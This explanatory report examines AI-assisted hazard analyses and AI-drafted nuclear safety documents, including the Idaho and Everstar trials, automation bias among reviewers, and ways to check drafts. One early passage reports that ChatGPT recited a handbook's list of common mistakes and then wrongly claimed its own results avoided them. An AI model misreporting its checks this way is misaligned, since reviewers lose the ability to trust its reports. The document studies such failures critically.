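This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because all 29 principles were in the prompt. The models did not copy them all into every analysis. The eight principles for running the tool almost never appeared when the system was a car's emergency brakes. But with no principles in the prompt, the weaker pair covered six of those eight, compared with three when given the full list. The researchers acknowledge this and report that an earlier result pointing the other way did not replicate. Their counts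 depend on keywords, which can miss a point in unusual wording or credit one that the analysis barely makes.

The 21 writing principles raised the share of requests handled fully safely from 10% to 80% in a test of 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing a standard that doesn't exist. Adding the other eight principles made no measurable difference. A company could reasonably adopt the 21 for this reason, but the test did not measure whether the tool finds more of the hazards in a real plant.

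In another experiment relevant to scope, the researchers gave the tool descriptions of itself that varied in length. The shortest, at 66 words, omitted the part that compares answers from several models, and the resulting analysis omitted the principle about that comparison. A model that reviews its own analysis usually starts from the same description, so it tends to miss the same things.

More reviews can recover hazards that the model missed by chance, as repeated runs of a HAZOP tool can. But if the reactor's description leaves out the air supply, every review will probably miss the hazards that involve it, even a review by a second model given the same description. If the two models agreed that the analysis was complete, their agreement would not be evidence that it covered those hazards.

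A model can also report that it has passed a check when it hasn't. Thomas found that ChatGPT correctly recited the handbook's list of common mistakes, then wrongly claimed that its own results avoided them. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the analysis avoids each mistake and ignore the model's assurance.

Self-review is still useful when the missing knowledge is general. When asked to criticise its work as an experienced radiographer would, Bard pointed out that staffing varies and that some patients have limited mobility or don't speak the language. Bard could raise these problems without knowing this particular hospital because most hospitals have them, but it could not have known whether the lift to the scanner was out of order.

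### Checks aimed at scope

The reviewer should first find out who drew the system boundary and why they put it there. If the air compressor belongs to the neighbouring unit, it may be missing from the reactor's drawings and therefore from the prompt. The prompt can also restrict the analysis. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides those they had listed, because in early trials it had suggested others, such as the water freezing. That was sensible in an experiment, but in a real study the same statement would suppress suggestions an engineer wants.

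Next, the reviewer can list everything that crosses the boundary or serves more than one part, and mark which safeguards need it. She should do this before reading the draft. For the reactor, the list might begin like this:

| Shared item | Feed shut-off valve | Emergency cooling valve | High-temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed air | Needs it | Needs it | |
| Electricity | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
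| Reactor thermometer | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Operator | | | Needs one to respond |

Any row with two or more entries marks a single failure that could disable several safeguards, and the hazard analysis should cover it. For each controller, including the operators, the reviewer should also ask what information it needs, where that information comes from, and how old it can be. These questions would quickly reveal the problem with the feed rate, because one controller sets the actual flow while the other takes a figure from the recipe.

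Information the model was never given is the hardest thing to check for. The reviewer can compare the documents in the prompt with the plant's records of changes, and ask operators and maintenance staff what the documents leave out. This may not be enough if everyone shares the same wrong belief. At Moerdijk, tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators continued to believe that a runaway reaction was impossible, although other Shell plants had already had similar incidents with the changed catalyst. A model that had read all the plant's documents would probably have repeated that belief. For each assumption that rules out a hazard, the reviewer should therefore ask when someone last tested it, what has changed since, and whether another site has had trouble.

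## AI-drafted safety documents for nuclear reactors

Before a company can run a nuclear reactor, it must submit a written explanation of why the reactor is safe, and a government agency must accept it. This gives an outside reviewer a chance to question mistaken beliefs like the one behind the Moerdijk explosion. In the United States, government laboratories and software companies are testing whether AI can draft these explanations.

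### What the documents contain

The Department of Energy (DOE) authorises test reactors at its own sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones. A developer seeking DOE approval first writes a preliminary documented safety analysis. It describes the facility and its safety equipment, analyses hazards and possible accidents, and explains how the operator will manage safety. The developer then writes a fuller version before the facility starts operating.

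An application to the NRC includes a safety analysis report, which covers much of the same material in a different format. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that the applicant must give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. The NRC continues to oversee the plant through construction, operation and decommissioning.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NRC spent over 250,000 staff hours on an application from the company NuScale and evaluated about two million pages. That is an average of about 7.5 minutes per page.

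Drafting a safety document is different from performing the analysis in it. An engineer performing the analysis works out how much radioactive gas could leak from the containment building in an accident, and what dose people outside would receive. Someone drafting the document finds that result, puts it in the right section and cites the calculation. If the calculation is wrong, a draft that reports it correctly will still contain the error. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) described a Microsoft tool it was about to test as doing only the drafting, with people verifying the drafts.

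### How Idaho planned its test

Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues planned to have the tool write the preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a test building at Idaho National Laboratory for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. DOE had already approved an analysis written by people, so safety analysts independent of its writers could compare the two section by section. They would use a checklist that included accuracy, completeness and the time taken.

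The tool would then rewrite the analysis in another format, and DOE staff would review it as if it were a real submission. The test would succeed if the document met DOE's acceptance criteria.

A case study by Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (February 2026) has the same title but covers much less. The tool wrote one chapter, which gives a general description of the plant and an overview of the safety case. The team used a new format with no public examples, and the approved analysis follows an older, quite different one, so the analysts had nothing to compare the chapter with directly. The case study does not report a mock review by DOE.

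The source material included design descriptions of the building, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation, and documents for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool splits these documents into chunks, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to each section, and gives them to a language model. The model was GPT-4o because of restrictions on the government's cloud service.

### One section from three models

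The Idaho team also compared the tool with two newer models, GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a section about the plant's major structures. The scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail and terms | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |
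| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The most serious error was in the safety limit on how fast the containment building may leak gas in a pressure test. The design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which appears in none of the source documents. A plant that tested against that figure could accept a building that leaks almost twice as much as the design allows. In an accident where radioactive gas escaped mainly through such leaks, the dose outside could also be almost twice as high.

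Claude's perfect score should be treated with some caution. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote Claude's description of the reactor's emergency shutdown system as an example of good technical detail. Claude wrote that the system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning that it acts when two of four channels detect danger, but then listed only three channels, A, B and C.

There may be an explanation, such as a fourth channel kept elsewhere, but a reviewer should ask for it. If each channel fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, a two-out-of-four system fails to shut the reactor down about once in 250,000 demands, and a two-out-of-three system about once in 3,400. A safety case based on a fourth channel that did not exist would therefore understate the probability of this failure by a factor of about 75.

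The comparison covers only one section, and the case study does not identify who gave the scores. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. But it suggests that a newer model would avoid many of GPT-4o's mistakes.

The errors also depended on the tool's settings, including how closely a chunk must match the prompt before the tool uses it. With a 20% threshold, the draft included features common at nuclear plants, such as decontamination facilities, that had no clear basis in this plant's documents. With a 100% threshold, it left out details such as wind and snow loads. Raising the threshold therefore risks replacing errors of commission with errors of omission. The team appears to have run most settings only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

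### What the safety analysts found

Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They gave comments instead of an error count, and the case study does not report how many analysts took part. Some of the content belonged to other reactors. The chapter described controlling the reaction with boric acid and cooling the core with an emergency system, neither of which is part of this design's safety case. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the maximum DOME can host.

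The chapter also contained few numbers and did not clearly identify which equipment was important to safety, partly because the software could not read tables or images in the source documents. The sources also lacked some values because the hypothetical reactor's design was unfinished.

Other faults were embarrassing but easy to see. The chapter contained leftover prompts, first-person comments and fragments of conversation between the AI agents. Some sections only described what they should contain.

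The tool's feature for checking consistency across a whole document was not working during the test. Documents written by people also need this kind of check, including the case study itself. In the case study, the Claude model is Sonnet 4.6 in one section and Sonnet 4.5 in another. It also says in one place that the prompts reflected what experts expected, and in another that experts had no input into them.

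### Where the 50% saving comes from

The analysts estimated that starting from the AI draft would save about 50% of the time compared with writing the analysis by hand. This is an informed guess because nobody timed them finishing the chapter, but Sinha Roy and colleagues later call the saving "demonstrated". In the March 2026 revision of their plan, they also give a possible reduction of up to 50% for both drafting and regulatory review, though they had not measured the effect on review.

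The estimated time saved by using an AI draft depends on how much checking the estimate includes. Suppose a chapter takes 100 hours to write by hand and 50 hours with an AI draft. If it contains 400 factual statements and tracing each one to its source takes five minutes, checking them all takes about 33 hours. If the 50-hour estimate left this work out, the saving falls from 50% to 17%. Engineers writing by hand also make mistakes, but they usually have the source open as they work, so tracing their statements should take less extra time.

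### A 208-page draft in one day

In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a second trial with the company Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories. Everstar's tool, Gordian, converted the preliminary safety analysis for the same hypothetical reactor into part of an NRC application. It produced 208 pages in one day. DOE says a team would usually need four to six weeks.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the draft was chapter 5 of the application. The inputs included the reactor's preliminary analysis and the safety analyses for DOME and the laboratory site, all written by experts. Experts also wrote instructions for each step, such as to cite a source for each claim. In its comparison, DOE does not report how long the experts spent on those instructions.

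An expert checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. DOE reports that the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth". Nuclear News reports that the expert gave a more modest assessment, saying the draft was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will revise.

The announcement does not state an error rate, how long the review took, or whether the expert was independent of the project. At the NuScale average of 7.5 minutes per page, 208 pages would take 26 hours, more than three working days.

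Gordian also listed information that the NRC would require but that was missing from the source documents. An applicant could use this list to fill the gaps before submitting. DOE calls the list comprehensive, but the announcement describes no test of that claim. The developers could test it by removing some required items from the source documents and counting how many Gordian reports as missing.

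A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool needed to get better at telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose operators normally keep a reactor's coolant between 6.0 and 6.4 megapascals, and the safety limit is 7.0. If the draft gives 7.0 as the top of the normal range, the number would still match one in the source, but operators could run the reactor with no margin.

DOE's near-term priority is a review tool that records discrepancies and helps people resolve them. For example, if two source documents give different leak limits, the tool could show both and record who chose between them and why. A drafting tool that silently picked one would hide the disagreement from the reviewer. DOE also plans an AI agent that compares drafts with NRC guidance and a scoring system that gives Gordian's work a confidence grade. A later pilot would use approved safety analyses from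 companies that volunteer.

### Whether writing is the bottleneck

Developers argue that AI should do the routine writing so that experts can spend their time on safety. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, estimates that AI can get a document 70% to 90% of the way to completion, but says the expert still has to examine it and is responsible for the result. In *AI For Permitting*, Microsoft's Lacich estimates that AI can save 25% to 75% of the cost of compiling new documents, but this is a seller's estimate.

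The best evidence for a clerical bottleneck comes from Argonne National Laboratory. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors. In the analysis, 95% of the interactions between the NRC and applicants involved no issue that blocked the application. Most of the interactions were requests for information, audits and similar steps.

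That suggests clearer and more complete applications could save a lot of time. But it does not show that 95% of the exchanges were unnecessary, because a regulator often has to ask a question to find out that there is no problem. The other 5% may also include the questions that matter most for safety.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that writing the documents is a way to make the people responsible for a reactor understand its risks. An engineer who writes the section on leaks has to open the calculation and might notice that it assumes too low a pressure. If AI writes the section, she may only check that the figure in the text matches the one in the calculation. The institute also expects automation bias to make subtle errors hard to see, and says that careful review could take longer than writing the document without AI.

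The argument about understanding is stronger for a new analysis than for Everstar's trial, where experts had already written the source documents. But even with expert-written sources, converting an analysis to another regulator's format raises substantive questions, such as whether a limit that satisfied DOE also satisfies the NRC.

The institute also cites a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. This evidence is less relevant here because models answer that kind of test from memory, while the Idaho and Everstar tools had the source documents. Having the documents reduces the risk of invented facts but doesn't remove it, as the false leak limit shows.

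The institute also cites a 2025 literature review in which two NASA researchers found no study that compared the costs of different ways of producing safety arguments or measured how automation affects the people supervising it. Idaho's untimed estimate provides little of that missing evidence.

A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the AI Now Institute fears that such deadlines will press reviewers to skip steps. Faster drafting could add to the pressure if more applications arrive at once, and researchers have formally modelled how time pressure affects review. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in this work. A ban would prevent the leak-limit error, but it would also stop an applicant from using a tool like Gordian only to look for gaps in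 a document that people had written.

### The regulator's position

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has said more about its own use of AI than about applicants' use. Its web page *Super Intelligence* (2026), updated on 4 November, says the agency uses AI to strengthen its review of complex applications. (The title follows an executive order on what agencies should call the technology.) The page sets no conditions for applications drafted with AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes an NRC group that has been looking for gaps in the rules on AI in regulated activities. DOE's team is seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing.

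NRC staff have a tool called SimplifAI, which uses selected documents and fixed prompts so that reviewers can trace its output. Nakanishi writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that it supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The agency's chief data officer said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham's report (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. At a workshop in September, the NRC's chief AI officer said the agency must achieve its goals without compromising the quality or independence of its decisions (FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*).

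That independence would be weaker if the applicant and the regulator used the same AI model, which might miss the same gap twice.

In October 2026, the NRC also finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from DOE and military reactor projects, which makes conversions like Everstar's more useful. The rule may matter soon, since DOE's Idaho office approved a preliminary safety analysis for the reactor company Oklo in June. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC will still review each application independently. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, raised concerns about civilian oversight.

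The same article quotes an NRC commissioner who told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks". Experienced reviewers are the most likely to notice when a fluent paragraph describes the wrong kind of reactor.

### Checking the draft and checking the analysis

Reviewers can check these drafts effectively by tracing each statement to its source, because the draft is supposed to contain almost nothing new. The reviewer checks whether the cited document exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether it is the current version for this reactor. Software can start by checking that every number in the draft appears in the cited section. In Idaho's comparison, Claude cited a document and section for each technical fact, while ChatGPT listed its sources without linking them to individual claims. A company should insist on a document and section for each fact, since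 this makes tracing much faster.

A second check compares the figures given for the same quantity wherever it appears. If chapter 1 gives a leak limit of 10,500 and the accident analysis uses 5,500, at least one is wrong. The table shows what each check can find.

| Error | Tracing to the source | Comparing values across the document | Checking the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented leak limit | Finds it | Finds it if another section has the right value | Finds it if the analyst compares her result with the draft |
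| Safety limit given as an operating range | Finds it only if the reviewer checks what the number means | May find it | May find it |
| Four-channel voting with three channels listed | Misses it if the source has the same conflict | Finds it | Finds it |
| Wrong calculation in the source | Misses it | Usually misses it | Can find it |
| Accident that nobody considered | Misses it | Misses it | May find it |

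To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source documents and check the draft against them. For example, she can take the engineering document that classifies the plant's safety equipment and tick off each item she finds in the draft. This would have exposed the chapter's vague account of which equipment matters for safety.

Checking a document against its sources, in either direction, doesn't test the engineering. Someone also has to repeat important calculations with different methods, question the assumptions and look for accidents that the analysis omits. Harter told Cowboy State Daily that he had spent four years building the reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. With models like these, reviewers can find errors in an applicant's calculations even when every sentence in the application matches its source.

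## What reviewing an AI draft does to the reviewer

An engineer who has just read an AI draft may search for hazards differently from one who hasn't. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique mathematically models how much this could harm a safety analysis. In the model's main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, the two together find only 68%.

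### How 85% could become 68%

Siddique describes four ways in which a draft could weaken a review. The first is framing. If an AI's analysis of a care robot focuses on mechanical failures and collisions, the engineer may not think of a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warnings. The second is attention. Checking listed hazards produces visible progress, while searching for missing ones may turn up nothing, so the engineer spends most of the review on the listed hazards.

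Third, an engineer who thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft may doubt herself and drop it. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

Suppose a machine has 100 hazards. The AI lists 65 and misses 35. If the draft had no effect on the engineer, she would find 85% of those 35, or about 30, for a total of 95. Siddique then multiplies her ability to find them by a factor for each effect:

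| Effect | Factor | Share of all hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94.8% |
| Framing | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Attention | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| Doubt | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| Shortened schedule | 0.6 | 68.0% |

The four factors multiply to about 0.1, so she finds three of the 35 missing hazards instead of 30.

Siddique calls these values illustrative, and they do not come from measurements of safety engineers. The attention factor matters most, since the result would be 75% without it. Using it means assuming that an engineer who spends 30% of her time searching finds 30% as many hazards as she would if she searched the whole time. That is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to find the easiest hazards early in a search.

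### Four ways to divide the work

Qi and colleagues had varied how much experts interacted with ChatGPT during an STPA. Siddique asks who should go first, and compares reviewing a draft with three alternatives:

| Way of working | What happens | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Review a draft | The AI writes the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Work separately, then merge | Three engineers and the AI each make a list, and a lead analyst combines them | 88% |
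| Use AI for formatting only | Engineers do the analysis, and the AI fills in templates and cross-references standards | 84% |
| Analyse first, then ask for gaps | An engineer finishes her own analysis, and the AI suggests what is missing | 90% |

The 88% comes almost entirely from the assumption that 12% of hazards lie in blind spots shared by all three engineers and the AI. Together, they find nearly all the other hazards.

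The 84% is the engineer's own 85%, reduced slightly to allow for the chance that the AI changes the analysis while formatting it. For example, an AI might merge two rows that look like duplicates but have different causes. Siddique assumes that such an error has a 3% chance of happening and would affect half the hazards. If the chance rose to 15%, the result would fall to about 79%.

When the engineer analyses first, she misses 15 of 100 hazards. The AI could find 65% of these on its own, but Siddique assumes that seeing her list makes it miss 30% of those, and that she accepts only 70% of its valid suggestions. The AI therefore adds about 4.8 hazards (15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7) to her 85, for a total of about 90.

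### Problems with the arithmetic

Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be before reviewing its draft is at least as good as working without it, and prints an answer of 74%. The formula actually gives 84%:

0.85 × (1 − 0.1008) / (1 − 0.1008 × 0.85) ≈ 0.836

Here 0.1008 is the product of the four factors. If an AI found 74% of the hazards, the total would be only 76%, below the engineer's 85%. A company that used the printed threshold could therefore approve a way of working that the model predicts will make its analyses worse.

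The 88% for separate work is also a poor comparison, because it uses three engineers while the 85% baseline uses one. Without the AI, the formula's result drops only from 87.9% to 87.8%, so the extra engineers account for nearly all of the benefit. With one engineer and the AI, the formula gives 84.3%, slightly less than the engineer finds alone. Simply adding the AI's findings to hers cannot lower her total. The result is lower because Siddique deducts shared blind spots from the merged result but not from the baseline.

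A fairer comparison would use three engineers in both arrangements. In Siddique's model, three engineers reviewing an AI draft would find 73%, which is still much worse than three working separately.

The 90% figure for analysing first leaves out the shortened schedule, although Siddique's definition of this arrangement includes it. If the shortened schedule makes the engineer's first analysis 15% less effective, the reduction Siddique suggests for separate work, the total falls to 81%. With the 40% reduction used for draft review, it falls to 67%, about the same as reviewing a draft. So in this model, analysing first is an improvement only if managers leave enough time for it.

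The model also counts only real hazards found, not false alarms, so an AI that listed every conceivable event would score 100%. Siddique cites the low validity rates in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* but credits them to Qi and colleagues instead of Lee, Park and colleagues. Even at the highest of those rates, 37%, an AI that listed 65 real hazards in one row each would add about 111 invalid rows, which would take about four and a half hours to read at 2.4 minutes a row. The draft-review formula cuts the engineer's searching by 70% to account for checking but gives her no credit for the invalid rows she removes.

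Part of the argument still holds after these corrections. Even if each of the four effects reduced the engineer's ability by only 10%, she would find 84.5% of the hazards by reviewing the draft, no better than working alone. But the model assumes she keeps everything valid in the draft, so it never predicts that a draft lowers the number of hazards found if the AI finds at least as many as she does. With a very capable AI, the question would be how many more hazards the engineer could add by searching before she reads the draft.

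### Professionals who followed wrong advice

Siddique's best-known evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Only 373 of them did the task that produced the result Siddique cites. They had to combine spreadsheet figures with clues in interview notes. The researchers chose this task because it was beyond the ability of GPT-4, the model the consultants used.

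In Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to prompting, so the two AI groups did 19 percentage points worse on average. Each group had about 120 people, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two AI groups, but the introduction did not solve the problem. GPT-4 had handled the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow its analysis.

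The other 385 consultants developed product ideas, a task that suited GPT-4 much better. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work.

Siddique describes the experiment as direct evidence that how people work with AI determines whether it helps. But the researchers randomly assigned access to AI and training in prompting, and did not assign anyone to analyse the case before using AI. The experiment is good evidence that professionals can accept a plausible but wrong answer from AI, but it can't show whether analysing the case first would have prevented this.

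Medical studies have measured automation bias more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

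In another experiment, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from accurate or deliberately biased AI. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased AI lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations to the biased advice hardly helped; accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. If these effects simply averaged out, AI would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 20% to 28% of its answers were flawed in this way. But a safety analysis can't treat every mistake as equally serious, as this average does.

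*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. In its randomised trial with pathologists, the AI's wrong diagnosis replaced a correct one in only 0.2% of observations. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without its help. A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI has therefore not necessarily been misled by it. The 0.2% rate also depends on how often the AI was wrong, because it covers all observations, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' lower percentages cover only wrong suggestions.

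Motivation and expertise may also explain why results differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The four that found no bias all tested experts on realistic tasks, and when bias did appear under those conditions, it was much weaker. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences.

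Safety engineers are experts working on familiar kinds of problems, so the largest effects in these studies may overstate the risk for them. But in most of the experiments, participants only had to give one answer to each question, while someone reviewing a hazard analysis must also notice what is missing from a long list.

### Software developers who started from a draft

Code review is closer to this task, because the reviewer has to find an unknown number of faults in a long document. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment with 29 developers, who on average had more than 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews, divided equally among three conditions:

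- The developers reviewed the code without help.
- They started from a review written by GPT-4.
- They started from a review that listed every planted fault, which they believed an AI had written.

GPT-4 found 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from its reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without help. The developers with GPT-4's reviews reported more problems in total, 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They also saved no time. Even developers who received a complete list of the planted faults took as long as the others, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

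The drafts seem to have changed where developers looked. Developers commented on 484 different lines of code in the 24 unaided reviews, compared with 371 in the 24 that started from GPT-4's drafts. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places already flagged in the draft.

These figures allow a rough test of Siddique's model. If the developers had searched for the faults GPT-4 missed as well as they normally did, they would have finished with about 71%. With Siddique's factors for framing, attention and doubt, the formula predicts 47%. The actual result was 50%, much closer to that prediction. This implies that the developers kept a little over a quarter of their usual ability to find faults that weren't in the draft.

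The test has weaknesses. It mixes an average with medians, and the faults GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would produce a similar result even if the draft had no effect on reviewers. The sample is also small. In the study's statistical model, the estimated effect of GPT-4's drafts on the odds of finding a fault is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. The experiment therefore shows only that the drafts did not produce a large improvement, and it doesn't rule out harm.

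Some reviewers spend more time on work when they believe AI was involved. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and rotated which parts were labelled across participants. The participants spent more time looking at the labelled code, up to 60% more when it was complex. Their eyes moved in similar steps with and without the label, which suggests that they read equally closely.

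Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic but did not count how many the participants found. The extra time may have helped, since an earlier study linked looking longer at faulty code with finding more faults. But looking longer at what a draft contains would not necessarily help a reviewer notice a hazard it leaves out.

Newer tools can also make a review seem more complete than it is. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on known defects, and the best caught about a third of them. That figure is not comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because the defects were different. In the same test, 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A developer who judged the tool by its comments would have good reason to like it but could not tell what it had missed.

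These developers worked on short programs rather than plants, and a missed fault would not have hurt anyone. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers try each way of working, and Stein notes that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is still limited.

### People who rely too little

Reviewers can also miss useful findings by giving the AI too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good suggestions or prompted the model poorly.

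The benefit can be much larger. Stein reports that, in a trial on chest pain, help from GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

In real clinics, doctors may not copy AI assessments as readily as laboratory studies suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes could also be similar because the doctors ignored advice that would have improved their decisions.

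Underreliance is a risk in Siddique's best arrangement, because an engineer who has just finished her own analysis may resist suggestions that it is incomplete. The model assumes that she rejects 30% of valid suggestions. She should have to give a reason for each rejection so that a colleague can check it.

### Remedies and what they cost

Engineers could do their own analysis before reading the AI's draft. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own, although they did not test this. The engineer would still do a full analysis, so the AI would save no time on that part of the work. Reading 50 AI suggestions at 2.4 minutes each would then take her about two hours, and in Siddique's example she would find about five more hazards. That is worth the time for a petrol tank but may not be for a storeroom.

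A company can improve on Siddique's version at almost no cost by having the AI make its list without seeing the engineer's. If her list no longer influenced the AI, the result in the model would rise from 90% to 92%. A computer can then mark the likely duplicates, but a person should confirm them in case two similar rows describe different causes.

The company should also keep a dated copy of the engineer's first list. Siddique points out that an independent assessor can't tell from a finished table whether engineers thought through the hazards themselves or merely accepted the ones an AI listed. The dated copy would show which hazards the engineer found before seeing the draft.

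**Planted errors.** Stein reports that training pilots with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warning them that failures are possible. A company that tests its reviewers by adding false rows and deleting correct ones could therefore help train them too. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with ten correct suggestions, so planting a few errors early might keep reviewers from assuming that a new tool is always right.

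Ten false rows would add only about 24 minutes of reading, but someone has to write convincing ones and make sure none remain in the final study. Ten are also too few to measure one reviewer's ability. If she finds eight, her true detection probability could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. The company would need results from several reviews before relying on the figure.

In Siddique's example, a manager cuts an analysis from 40 hours to 24 because an AI can write the first draft. At $1,000 for an eight-hour day, that saves $2,000 in reviewer time. But the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment saved no time even with a complete list of faults, so a manager should measure the saving before shortening the schedule.

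Stein warns that even reviewers with months to work may gradually stop checking an AI that is usually right, and lose the skills they would need when it is wrong. Stein recommends periodic reviews without AI to maintain those skills. These cost as much as any other manual review, so a company could do them on a few studies each year.

Adding reviewers may help less than a manager expects. In research that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed that someone else had checked. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both commission and omission. A company could therefore assign each section of the plant to a named engineer, who must explain how she looked for missing hazards.

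The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. If a worksheet lets an engineer accept a row with one click but makes her fill in a form to reject it, she will probably accept more wrong rows. Requiring one click for either choice would be an easy change.

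Developers can also have the AI withhold answers when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that withholding answers reduced overall harm but led them to miss more cases. In a hazard analysis, a reviewer might similarly take an empty row to mean no hazard. The software should label the row "not analysed" and require the reviewer to complete it, though a label may not fully prevent the mistake.

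### An engineer-led tool from Fraunhofer

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS has built a tool, AS-PHALT, that adds human checks at several points instead of leaving them all to the end. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes three phases:

1. The engineer writes a short description of the system. The AI turns it into a list of what the system should do, and the engineer corrects this list.
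2. The AI uses the corrected list and standard categories of hazard to suggest hazards in a fixed format. The engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant rows and refines the rest.
3. The AI proposes ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, from which the tool calculates how reliable the safeguards need to be.

The first checkpoint is valuable because a mistake in the system description could affect every hazard that follows. If the AI assumed that a robot arm works behind a fence when people work beside it, the engineer could correct one line instead of dozens of rows. The fixed format also makes versions easier to compare.

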